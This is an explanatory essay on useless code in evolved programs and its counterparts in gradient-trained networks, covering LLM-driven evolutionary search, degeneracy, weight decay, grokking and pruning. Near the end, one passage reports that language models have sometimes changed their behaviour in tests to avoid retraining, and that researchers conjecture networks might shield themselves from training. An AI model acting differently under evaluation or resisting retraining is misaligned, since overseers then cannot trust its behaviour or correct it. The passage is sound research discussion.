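For some very simple problems, researchers can prove how long a search takes with and without size control. In one of these, MAJORITY, a program is a tree whose leaves are symbols, and its score depends only on how often each symbol appears. Each of n variables has a positive and a negative symbol. A variable adds one point if its positive symbol appears at least once, and at least as often as its negative symbol. The shortest perfect program therefore has n symbols, one positive symbol for each variable.

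The search keeps one program at a time. It randomly inserts, deletes or replaces symbols, and accepts the new version if its fitness is no worse. Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018), in *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming*, proved these bounds on the average number of steps, where T is the number of symbols in the starting program:

| Rule for equal fitness | How the average number of steps grows |
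|---|---|
| Accept only if no longer | In proportion to T + n log n |
| Accept any length | No faster than T log T + n (log n)³ |

Idle symbols can therefore slow this search only by logarithmic factors. Doerr and colleagues proved that the search without size control can need T log T steps when there is a single variable, so the slowdown is real in that case. But idle symbols do unusually little harm in MAJORITY, because those in one part of the tree don't affect the other parts.

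Size can also be a separate goal. The search then keeps a program unless another is at least as good on both fitness and size, and better on one. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) describes how such a search can find the shortest program for each possible score on MAJORITY. The user can then choose between these trade-offs without setting a penalty in advance.

Small changes to MAJORITY can make size control either harmful or essential. Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues studied three variants in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018), using a search that changes one symbol at a time.

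In the first variant, a variable's positive symbols must outnumber its negative ones by a set margin, such as two. If a program has no symbols for a variable, adding one positive symbol makes it longer without raising its fitness. Tie-breaking by length rejects this change, so the search never adds the second symbol. Kötzing and colleagues proved that if the starting program has fewer than n symbols, this search never finds a perfect program. Without tie-breaking, the search did well in experiments. Adding the first symbol is a neutral change, like those that helped Miller and Thomson's searches.

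A second variant requires at least two thirds of a variable's symbols to be positive. The third has the same requirement but also gives a small bonus for larger majorities. The bonus rewards programs for adding more copies of symbols that already count, so without size control they keep growing. Meanwhile, variables that don't yet count collect random positive and negative symbols, which makes a two-thirds majority increasingly unlikely. With three random symbols, the chance that at least two are positive is 50%, but with 30, the chance that at least 20 are positive is about 5%. As a result, a fixed share of the variables will almost certainly never count.

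| What a variable needs to count | Search with tie-breaking by length | Search without size control |
|---|---|---|
| A margin of two or more | Never succeeds from a small start | Succeeds in experiments |
| A two-thirds majority | Succeeds | Succeeds in experiments, but more slowly |
| A two-thirds majority, with a bonus for larger ones | Succeeds | Fails |

Kötzing and colleagues also proved that a simple form of crossover solves all three variants efficiently with tie-breaking. It joins two whole programs, and further search then removes the surplus symbols. One parent can supply variables that the other lacks, so the search no longer has to build each majority one symbol at a time. So preferring short programs can be safe if another operation can add several useful pieces at once.

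### Why a size limit can speed up growth

Poli, Dignum and their colleagues found that size limits make programs grow faster early in a run. They attribute this to crossover bias, since a limit encourages small programs to build up.

Copying a parent in place of each rejected child can have a similar effect. Parents close to the limit produce the most oversized children, so they get the most copies, and crossover can't damage a copy. Suppose crossover damages half of the children that are within the limit. If a small program's children are never too large, 50% of its offspring are undamaged. If 40% of a larger program's children are over the limit, exact copies replace them, and half of the other 60% are undamaged, so 70% of its offspring are undamaged. The larger program therefore spreads faster, and the population moves towards the limit.

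The computer could instead avoid the extra copies by accepting oversized children but giving them such bad scores that they never reproduce. Repeating the crossover until a child fits also avoids the copies, but it gives crossover more chances to produce tiny programs.

### Removing introns during a run

Simplifying programs in the population saves time, but it can hurt the search. Ratle and Sebag's *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites Koza's 1992 book for the observation that removing introns in every generation significantly reduced performance. The protection theory could explain this, since without idle code every crossover hits working code. Removal would also destroy unused code that later changes might have connected to the output. Linear systems avoid both problems by removing idle code only from the copy they run.

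Ratle and Sebag tested whether a search needs introns by building a system without crossover. It stores a grammar, a set of rules for building formulas, and gives each rule a weight. One rule might turn an expression into an operation on two smaller expressions, and another might turn it into a variable. In each generation the system creates 500 programs from scratch, choosing rules in proportion to their weights. It then slightly raises the weights of the rules used in the two best programs and lowers those of the rules used in the two worst.

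The task was to rediscover a formula for how a material stretches under a constant force. This grammar system and standard genetic programming each had 20 runs, and each run tested 2 million programs. The best version of the grammar system, which had separate weights for each level of the tree, found the formula in 5 runs, while standard genetic programming never found it. Average program size stayed almost constant in the grammar system, but in standard genetic programming it fell at first and later grew exponentially.

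This was only one problem, and the grammar had the further advantage of excluding formulas with inconsistent physical units, such as those that add seconds to metres. Ratle and Sebag report that the new system also beat an earlier one that combined this kind of grammar with crossover, but they don't show those results.

The experiment is good evidence that a search can succeed without accumulating introns. It doesn't contradict Koza's observation, because the grammar system creates every program from scratch and so has no offspring for idle code to protect.

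## Useless code when language models write the mutations

The systems described so far change code at random. In newer ones, a language model (an AI system trained to predict text) reads a program and writes the change. Language models learn from code that people wrote, and they can aim for an improvement, so we might expect them to leave less idle code. Two earlier searches that used random mutations provide a baseline.

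### Learning algorithms evolved from scratch

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved complete learning algorithms from 65 basic operations, such as adding two vectors (lists of numbers) or taking a sine. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions, and one to learn from the correct answers. The search began with empty programs, and random mutations inserted, removed or altered instructions. The main task was to tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs. The best program got 84.1% of unseen images right, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed neural network.

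That program had 26 instructions. A dependency trace, much like the backward trace for linear programs, removed nine that had no effect on the predictions. Some of the other 17 did very little. For example, one replaced the prediction error with its sine, but the error always lay between −1 and 1, where a number and its sine are similar (the sine of 0.5 is 0.48). Deleting this instruction didn't significantly change the accuracy.

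To find out which parts mattered, Real and colleagues deleted six sections of the code, one at a time. After each deletion they retuned all the program's constants, because a harmless deletion could look harmful if the old constants no longer suited the program. Four deletions reduced accuracy, by between 0.16 and 4.11 percentage points. The other two made no significant difference, so they left those sections out.

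Other evolved programs contained code that looked meaningful but served only to produce a convenient number. Some calculated the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as the length of a vector. That length happened to be a good learning rate during the search, when 16 numbers described each image, but the full images have 3,072 numbers. If each number is typically about 1, the length of the vector rises from 4 to about 55, which may be a terrible learning rate. Replacing the expression with a constant and tuning that constant restored the performance.

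### How Lion went from 21 statements to six

An optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient, the slopes calculated during training, into changes to a network's weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved an optimiser called Lion, starting from a standard one called AdamW. Each mutation inserted, deleted or altered one statement. Chen and colleagues deliberately allowed redundant statements, arguing that a search limited to such small changes needs them as intermediate steps towards larger ones. Miller and Thomson had made a similar case for unconnected nodes.

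By the end of the search, an average of 69.8% of statements were redundant across five runs. About 89% of new programs performed the same computation as an earlier one, so the computer could look up their scores instead of training another network.

The program that became Lion had 21 statements. In the table below, g is the gradient, and m and v are variables that the program can carry over from one training step to the next.

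| Part of the evolved program | Why Chen and colleagues could remove or shorten it |
|---|---|
| Eight statements, including one that computes v − v | No output depends on them |
| A statement that stores a value in m at the end of each step | The next step overwrites m before using it |
| Two statements that limit g and take its arcsine | Quality didn't drop without them |
| Three statements that square m, take the square root, and divide m by the result | A single sign operation does the same |
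| Two statements that average g with stored values | One stored average is enough |

A dependency trace finds only the first group. It keeps the statement that stores a value in m, because m is one of the program's outputs and the trace covers a single training step.

The three statements in the fourth row are unoptimised code. If m is −3, they produce 9, then 3, then −3 / 3 = −1. Deleting any one of them would change the result, but replacing all three with a sign operation would not.

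Merging the averages changed the program. Constants of 0.9 and 1.1 together have the same effect as a single constant of 0.99, so the stored average keeps 99% of its old value at each step. But the second constant in the evolved program was 1.109, which makes the combined constant about 0.998. The influence of an old gradient then takes more than 300 steps to halve, compared with about 70 at 0.99. Lion is therefore the evolved program with its idle code removed and its averaging changed. Chen and colleagues ran their main tests on this short version. It beat AdamW on many image tasks, but the two were not significantly different on some large language and image-text datasets.

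Real and colleagues treated the reappearance of code in independent searches as a hint that the code is useful. The sign operation has some further support by that standard. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, although its optimiser kept more of AdamW's components.

### Search with a language model

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is one of the systems that established the newer approach. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, describe the loop that such systems share:

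1. A database stores the programs found so far, with their scores.
2. The system picks a parent, usually favouring high scores.
3. A language model receives the parent's code and writes an edit, often with a short explanation. If it receives several parents, it combines their ideas.
4. An evaluator supplied by the user runs the new program and scores it, and the program joins the database.

Only the third step is fundamentally different from genetic programming. Longer programs still receive no penalty unless the user includes length, or something related such as running time, in the score.

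Language models explain their edits, but the resulting programs can still be hard to understand. Liang and colleagues asked eight engineers and researchers to explore a run of 50 programs. The participants consistently reported that they couldn't tell from the code and scores what strategy each program used. Two of them found the model's descriptions of its edits most helpful, once they noticed them.

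### Growth and repetition in 121 runs

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of these systems, each lasting 100 rounds. The runs covered four frameworks, five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles into a space, and ten came from programming contests.

In the mathematical runs, the best program ended with a median of 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numeric constants as it started with. The contest programs started out long and stayed close to their original size.

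The final programs grew far less than in classical runs, partly because they had inherited very few edits. The chain of parents from the start to the best program had a median of six edits in mathematics and four in the contests. Most of the other programs were dead ends. Growing by a third in six edits is about 5% per edit, and a hundred inherited edits at that rate would make a program more than 100 times longer, though the data don't show that growth would continue at that rate.

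Some of the growth was probably useful, since scores rose too. Pelleriti and colleagues' software can delete parts of a saved program and rerun the evaluator, which would help separate useful code from useless code. But their growth figures are only counts of lines and constants, so they don't show how much of the added code was useless.

The clearest waste was in the search itself. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the models added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. In one run, an edit changed the cooling rate, a constant, from 0.99992 to 0.99988. A few rounds later another edit changed it back, and the cycle repeated.

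The main text describes the restored lines behind the 30% figure as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the figure also counts lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. The rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues see this as a growing inefficiency, but some increase would occur anyway, because deleted lines accumulate and new lines have more to match.

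The amount of repetition also depends on how the model writes its changes. On one contest task, 20% of a model's changed lines were earlier lines with different numbers when it edited the existing code, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program each time.

### How much came from tuning constants

The most common edits changed numeric constants. Edits that added or removed a software library, sped up the code, or replaced a central part of the algorithm were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

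Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much tuning the constants alone could improve evolved programs. They took programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure fixed, and used a standard tuning method to try 24 combinations of constants. This improved 22 of 36 programs. They compared 15 tuned programs with the best program from the full run, and 13 matched or beat it. On one geometry problem, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

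On these mathematical tasks, much of the later evolution was an inefficient way to adjust numbers. The test shows that similar scores were usually possible without the code added later. It doesn't prove that this code was useless, because the code may have improved the score in a different way.

The contest runs show that a program can overfit without growing. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 of them on private tests that the search had not used. In nine, the private score fell although the public score had risen. On one problem, one framework gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while another lost 1,610. So an evolved program's length is a poor guide to whether it will work on new cases.

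### An elaborate probe for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from a simple probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers then compared the starting probe with a good design from early in the run and the best one from the end.

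The starting probe takes a weighted average of the evidence across a prompt, so a very long prompt can dilute the evidence of a short attack. The early design instead uses the strongest evidence from any point in the prompt. The late design uses both the strongest and the weakest evidence, adds gates that scale the signals, and trains with two extra penalties.

| Probe | Test error | Test error if missed attacks count a fifth as much | Score on public tasks (1 is perfect) |
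|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probe | 3.53% | 0.94% | 0.983 |
| Early design | 2.87% | 0.96% | 0.983 |
| Late design | 2.53% | 0.96% | 0.983 |

On the main measure, the simple early design achieved two thirds of the total improvement. Most of the benefit came from long prompts, where the starting probe missed 88% of attacks, the early design 8% and the late design 5%. Neither evolved design beat the starting probe when missed attacks counted for less, or on the public tasks, where the test data resembled the training data.

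Test results improved less than the search scores had suggested, which Kramár and colleagues attribute partly to noise. A probe's score depends on its random starting weights, so the search can select designs that were merely lucky. The team reduced this problem by training each design several times. The comparison is between whole designs, so it doesn't show which of the late additions were unnecessary.

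The late programs also contained strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues think a prompt that asked the model for crazy ideas probably caused them. Comments never run, so they are inviable code by the definitions used for evolved programs. But they can still influence later programs if the language model sees them when it writes the next edit, whereas classical genetic programming has no language model to read idle code.

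### Comparison with classical bloat

Language models weaken some of the causes of bloat. Random mutations that change one statement at a time need intermediate steps to make a large change, but a model can write the whole change at once. In one of the mathematical runs, a single edit expanded a three-line stub into more than 120 lines. Padding should also protect programs less, because a model doesn't choose at random where to edit.

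Models sometimes delete code on purpose, too. One edit removed the last phase of a program for a geometry problem, and the program's score rose. But the edit also changed several constants, so the deletion may not have caused the improvement.

Other causes of useless code remain. Scores usually ignore length, and far more long programs than short ones still produce any given behaviour. The models' tendency to write code like people's may keep programs from drifting towards the long versions, since people rarely write a line that computes v − v. If so, the protection depends on how strong that tendency is, and longer runs would test it better than these.

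The unnecessary code that does build up is also likely to be harder to find. Lion's ancestor contained statements that no output depended on, and a quick trace could identify them. An unnecessary gate in a probe or an extra phase in a search program slightly affects the result, so a trace would keep it. Finding such code requires slower deletion tests like those of Real and colleagues, preferably on data not used in the search.

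## Which causes carry over to gradient descent

A network has as many weights at the end of training as at the start, so it can't bloat as a tree does. But some causes of useless code don't depend on length and could also operate during gradient descent.

| Cause in evolved programs | Counterpart in training a network |
|---|---|
| Crossover bias | None, because training doesn't swap pieces between networks |
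| Removal bias | None, because a step changes the values of weights without inserting or removing any |
| Hitchhiking | Little, because each weight has its own slope |
| Deep changes do less harm | Little, because a weight with a weak effect on the output usually has a small slope |
| Many programs share one behaviour | Yes, many weight settings share one behaviour |
| Protection from damage | Partial, because noise in training can favour settings that tolerate small changes |

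By Price's theorem, programs grow when larger ones have more offspring. An ordinary training run has a single network of fixed size and no offspring, so it has no equivalent of this growth.

Hitchhiking mostly doesn't carry over, because it depends on selection copying whole programs. Gradient descent instead adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the error. If a weight has no effect, its gradient is zero and the step doesn't change it. Idle weights therefore don't multiply, but gradient descent alone doesn't remove them either.

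### Many weight settings with the same behaviour

Take a small network that computes 3x when x is positive. Unit A reads x with an incoming weight of 1, turns negative values into zero, and passes the result on with an outgoing weight of 3. Unit B reads y with an incoming weight of 5, but its outgoing weight is 0:

```
output = 3 × max(0, 1 × x) + 0 × max(0, 5 × y)
```

B's incoming weight could be 5, −2 or a million without changing the output. This weight is like the inviable piece (y − 7) in the earlier tree, which was multiplied by zero.

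Now remove B and split A into two copies, with outgoing weights of 1 and 2:

```
output = 1 × max(0, x) + 2 × max(0, x)
```

This is like the unoptimised code x + (x + x). Deleting either copy changes the output. The outgoing weights could also be 1.5 and 1.5, or −7 and 10, because only their sum matters, but changing one of them alone gives wrong answers.

Gradient descent can put an idle unit to use more easily than evolution can an idle branch. The branch in the tree stays idle until a random change alters the zero. In the network, if B's signal would reduce the remaining error, the slope for B's outgoing weight is nonzero and the next step connects B. The exception is a unit whose input is negative for every training example. It always outputs zero, so all its weights have a slope of zero, and it stays idle unless changes elsewhere in the network shift its inputs.

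### Measuring degeneracy

Researchers call this many-to-one relationship degeneracy. Counting the weights that can change freely is a crude measure of it, because it misses trade-offs such as the one between the two copies of A. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, offers a more general measure. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapted that measure to the neighbourhood of a single trained network.

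The idea is to measure the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss (the error that training minimises) is within a small amount ε of the minimum. That volume shrinks as ε does, and the local learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the formula, which holds for very small ε:

```
volume ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1)
```

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number. When m is 1, the last factor disappears and only ε^λ matters. The next table shows how much each kind of weight contributes to λ in that case, if each affects the loss independently.

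| How the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value | Distance it can move when ε = 0.01 | Distance when ε = 0.0001 | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square of the distance | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1/2 |
| With the fourth power | 0.32 | 0.1 | 1/4 |
| Not at all | Any | Any | 0 |

If all d weights are of the first kind, λ is d/2. B's incoming weight contributes nothing, and the two outgoing weights of the split unit together contribute 1/2 instead of 1. A low λ therefore means high degeneracy, but it doesn't show which weights are redundant.

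*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calculates the values for a tiny network that compresses six features into two dimensions. Moving from a solution that represents five features to one that represents all six fixes three previously free numbers. The coefficient rises by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5, and the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048.

Singular learning theory predicts a bias towards solutions with lower coefficients, as *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between loss and degeneracy. With n training examples, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly:

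```
n × loss + λ × log n
```

Suppose solution P has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50, while solution Q has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10. With 1,000 examples, P scores about 445 and Q about 179, so the theory favours the simpler but less accurate Q. With 100,000 examples, P scores about 10,576 and Q about 11,115, so the theory favours the more accurate P.

Langdon and Poli used a similar counting argument to explain why programs grow, but in a network of fixed size the argument favours solutions that need few weights. Such solutions leave the other weights free to vary, so they have more equivalent versions. Similarly, in linear programs of fixed length, simple behaviours leave more room for idle instructions. A network can therefore have a small working part even if it is degenerate, and the degeneracy may even help to produce it.

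The prediction may not hold for every training run, because it comes from a statistical average over all possible weight settings, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. The coefficient is also hard to estimate in large networks. But *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that estimates for language models with up to 6.9 billion weights had a close linear relationship with how coarsely the weights could be rounded before the loss rose by a set amount (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the coefficient can also distinguish networks that differ in complexity but have similar training losses.

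*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the local volume instead of the rate at which it shrinks. This takes fewer samples and also works for networks that have not reached a minimum.

### Noise and flat regions

In genetic programming, random changes keep damaging offspring, which favours programs that tolerate damage. Gradient steps are also noisy, though not random in the same way. Training usually calculates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step differs a little from the one the full data would give.

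In 2021 Samuel Smith and colleagues calculated the average effect of this noise. With a small learning rate, training behaves roughly as if the loss included an extra penalty:

```
effective loss = loss + (learning rate / 4) × average squared slope across batches
```

Suppose that two weight settings both have a loss of 0.01, and that in each case two batches give a weight equal and opposite slopes, so the average slope is zero. The slopes might be 0.2 and −0.2 in a flat region, and 2 and −2 in a sharp one. With a learning rate of 0.001, the penalty is 0.00001 in the flat region and 0.001, a tenth of the loss, in the sharp one. Training therefore tends to move towards the flat region, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less.

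This resembles selection for robustness, but the pressure stops when the network fits every batch perfectly, because every slope is then zero. The pressure from crossover doesn't stop when programs become perfect. Crossover still damaged a few of Langdon's perfect trees, which was enough to keep the trees growing.

Evolution strategies are an intermediate case. They improve a network by testing many copies with randomly altered weights. In 2018 Joel Lehman and colleagues showed that this method tends to find weights that still work after random changes, because it optimises the average score of the altered copies.

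The evidence is mixed on whether flat regions also contain the best networks. Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that flatness can depend on how a network's weights are scaled. Unit A computes the same thing with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.3 as it does with weights of 1 and 3. But adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight now changes the output by x instead of 0.1x, so the squared error is 100 times as large. The rescaled network looks much sharper, although it behaves identically. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem because it is the same for equivalent networks.

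In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested measures of sharpness that adjust for rescaling. These measures were also poor guides to how well networks did on new data, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data unlike the training set.

### Weight decay as a size penalty

Many training runs include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form, the rule is:

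```
new weight = weight × (1 − learning rate × decay) − learning rate × slope
```

An unused weight has a slope of zero, so only weight decay changes it. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 0.9999. It halves in about 6,900 steps and falls to a thousandth of its value in about 69,000. Without decay, it would indefinitely keep its current value, which may be the random number it started with.

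A weight that the network needs barely shrinks, because training to reduce the error pushes it back up. In the earlier one-weight network, where the correct weight was 3, a decay of 0.1 would make the weight settle at about 2.96. Weight decay therefore separates idle parts from useful ones better than a length penalty on programs, which is the same for every instruction.

Weight decay is less effective at removing duplicate units. It penalises the sum of the squared weights. A single unit that computes 3x has the smallest penalty when its incoming and outgoing weights are both √3, and their squares add up to 6. Two copies that each compute half of 3x can have four weights of √1.5, whose squares also add up to 6, so merging them would not reduce the penalty. Weight decay can therefore leave duplicates, the counterpart of unoptimised code, in place, although it removes the counterpart of inviable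 code.

Decay can also make an idle unit harder to reuse. The gradient of a unit's incoming weight is proportional to its outgoing weight, and vice versa. If both weights have shrunk to 0.001, both gradients are small and the unit recovers slowly. Simplifying programs during an evolutionary run has a similar drawback.

### Clean-up after memorising

Small networks sometimes memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

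In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. In one run with weight decay, it got at least 99% of the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but its score on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% after about 79,000.

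Neel Nanda and colleagues had looked inside a similar network in 2023. The regular structure behind the general rule developed gradually, long before the score on unseen problems rose. A clean-up phase followed, in which the memorising parts faded. Weight decay is a natural explanation for this phase. Once the general rule gives the right answers, the memorised ones are no longer needed to fit the training data, so weight decay shrinks the weights that store them. The score on unseen problems rises because those weights stop interfering.

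Sheppard and colleagues also measured how weight decay affects the timing. Across eight runs, the median time to reach 99% on unseen problems was 98,000 steps with a decay of 0.03 and 1,255,000 without decay. All eight runs without decay eventually reached 99%, so decay speeds up grokking but isn't essential. Other researchers have seen grokking even while the weights were growing overall. The timing doesn't show how much memorising structure remained at the end.

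### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a special case in which networks trained by gradient descent were messier inside than evolved ones. We might expect the reverse if evolution fills programs with useless code and gradient descent does not.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image came from a small network that took a pixel's position and distance from the centre and output its colour. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the site mutated and combined their networks to make the next 15. The networks started small and occasionally gained units. There was no target image. Visitors could continue from images that others had published, and one line of descent led to an image of a skull.

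Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that does exactly the same computation. They then gave the same layers new random weights and trained them by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps on a 256-by-256-pixel image, the new skull looked the same as the original.

A unit's responses to all the pixels form an image, so the researchers could see what each unit did. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and the units produced only 24 distinct patterns in total. The trained network's patterns were irregular, and left-right symmetry appeared only at the output.

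In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changing single weights distorted the image in meaningless ways. Networks for images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what one part could, such as the two sides of a face. It is entangled because features that should vary separately, such as an apple and its stem, change together. The fracturing resembles unoptimised code. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent when we only observe their outputs but different when we intervene. Similarly, x + (x + x) and 3 × x give the same output until a mutation changes them.

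#### How far the comparison goes

Kumar and colleagues found that the trained networks were just as irregular with the simple units common in modern networks. The difference also remained when they looked at combinations of units instead of single ones, and when they changed many weights together in random directions.

The result doesn't show that evolution in general produces cleaner networks. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the algorithm behind Picbreeder to evolve networks toward fixed target images from the site, without people choosing which images to evolve further. These networks also bloated, ending up with significantly more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the open-ended search mattered more than the algorithm. Among the skull image's ancestors, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like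 a skull, and later images built on it.

The comparison also lacked noise from random batches, because each training step used every pixel, and the description of the training mentions no weight decay. Either process might have tidied the trained networks. The study covers only three images, all notable finds from a site where people made thousands of them, and each network had to learn just one.

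The evidence on large language models is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 gets such sums right. Kumar and colleagues note that this could mean either that the mechanisms merged or that they are still separate and more training data hid this.

#### Attempts to get cleaner networks

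Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* and its accompanying paper, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), later tested which causes matter by replacing the human visitors with AI agents that could see the images. The evolutionary algorithm was the same as the original site's. When the researchers altered the network behind a skull the agents had evolved, the image changed more smoothly than the gradient-trained skull did, but its features were less cleanly separated than those of the human-bred skull. Human judgement thus seems to help, but an open-ended search produces some of the same structure without it.

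Gradient descent can also do better if the network has suitable wiring. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the pattern of connections from an evolved network and retrained the other weights from random values. With the right settings, this produced partly clean features, many of them symmetric. Kumar and colleagues had earlier tried training the original evolved wiring without converting it to layers, but all three attempts got stuck before reproducing the skull.

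In another experiment, Do and colleagues took a dense trained network and repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. Weight decay leaves this kind of redundancy in place. Removing it cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining features more regular.

To score the networks, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and asked an AI model whether the image still showed the same object. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero, while networks of the same size made by removing near-duplicates scored above zero. The score therefore depended on which connections remained, as well as how many. A weakness of the test is that a weight that does nothing would also pass.

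Sheppard and colleagues changed the training objective instead. They added a second network that compresses the main network's internal activity into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The new objective penalises the main network for activity that the second one can't reconstruct, which encourages regular patterns. On the Picbreeder butterfly, this produced more symmetric features than ordinary gradient descent, though results varied between runs and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate. On modular division, the best version cut the median time to generalise from 98,000 steps to 8,000. Ordinary training may therefore produce irregular networks because nothing in its objective rewards regular ones.

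Cleaner structure seems to help networks retain what they have learned. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) compared networks that compute the absolute value of x. In the hand-built networks, one weight could set the slope on both sides of zero, while ordinary trained networks handled the two sides separately. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained both types to a different slope and back, using only positive values of x, and then tested them on negative ones. The hand-built networks forgot much less, and the Picbreeder networks showed a similar advantage on images. The advantage depends on the new task fitting the existing structure. If the new slope was too different, retraining could break the symmetry between the two sides.

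### The dispute over the analogy

The best-known comparison between evolution and gradient descent is about goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that natural selection optimised humans for reproduction, yet people use contraception. By analogy, training an AI system towards a goal may not give it that goal.

Quintin Pope argues that gradient descent is more like human learning within a lifetime than like evolution, because evolution shaped the brain's learning machinery, while gradient descent directly adjusts the network that acts. Other critics compare training to selective breeding, since developers choose the data and rewards. They add that gradient descent corrects every weight at each step, whereas breeders must wait for useful variation to appear.

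A more technical version of the analogy rests on two equations with the same form. The first, which the biologist Russell Lande published in 1979, describes how selection changes the average traits of a population. The second describes how a small gradient step changes a network's outputs:

```
change in traits  = G × selection pressure on the traits
change in outputs = −learning rate × K × slope of the loss for the outputs
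```

G describes which heritable traits vary together, and K describes which outputs change together when the weights change. In both cases, the change depends on the external pressure and on the variation available to the system. But both equations describe changes in behaviour, so they can't be used to predict whether idle structure, which doesn't currently affect behaviour, accumulates. That depends on details such as crossover, noise and weight decay, where the two processes differ.

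Some alignment researchers conjecture that a network could develop structure that shields it from further training, much as idle code can shield a program from crossover. Weights with zero gradient stay unchanged in training without weight decay, but only because they have no effect on the loss. Language models have sometimes changed their behaviour in tests to avoid retraining, which is evidence of strategic behaviour but not of a protective structure in the weights.

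## How much of a trained network can be removed

Training can leave a network with idle or duplicate parts, and since around 1990 engineers have pruned such parts to make networks smaller and faster. But a network can survive the loss of a part for three quite different reasons:

| Why the part can go | Earlier example | What would reveal the reason |
|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | Unit B, with an outgoing weight of 0 | The output stays the same on every possible input |
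| It duplicates another part | Either copy of unit A, if the other copy's weight can change to make up for it | Performance drops if both copies go |
| It serves inputs that the test lacked | The branch for x > 10 in a program tested only on 1, 2 and 3 | Performance drops on other inputs |

Most pruning studies measure how well the smaller network does on a few tests, which often can't tell these reasons apart.

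### Choosing what to remove

The simplest method deletes the weights closest to zero. But a weight's effect also depends on the signal it multiplies. Suppose part of a network correctly computes 0.5 × x + 0.1 × z, where x is usually about 1 and z about 20. Deleting the larger weight changes the output by about 0.5, while deleting the smaller one changes it by about 2.

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Yann Le Cun, John Denker and Sara Solla estimated the damage from the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as a weight moves. At the end of training the slope itself is close to zero, so the curvature determines how fast the loss rises. Deleting a weight moves it all the way to zero, which gives:

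```
increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × weight²
```

If the loss is the squared error, the curvature in this example is twice the square of the signal:

| Weight | Signal | Curvature | Estimated increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | ½ × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 800 | ½ × 800 × 0.01 = 4 |

Pruning by size would delete the 0.1 first, although it matters 16 times as much.

Le Cun and colleagues tried the formula on a network of about 2,600 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Using it to choose which weights to delete did much less damage than pruning by size. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as before even after they deleted 60% of its weights. The formula predicted the damage accurately for the first 30% of deletions, then underestimated it, partly because it treats each deletion separately.

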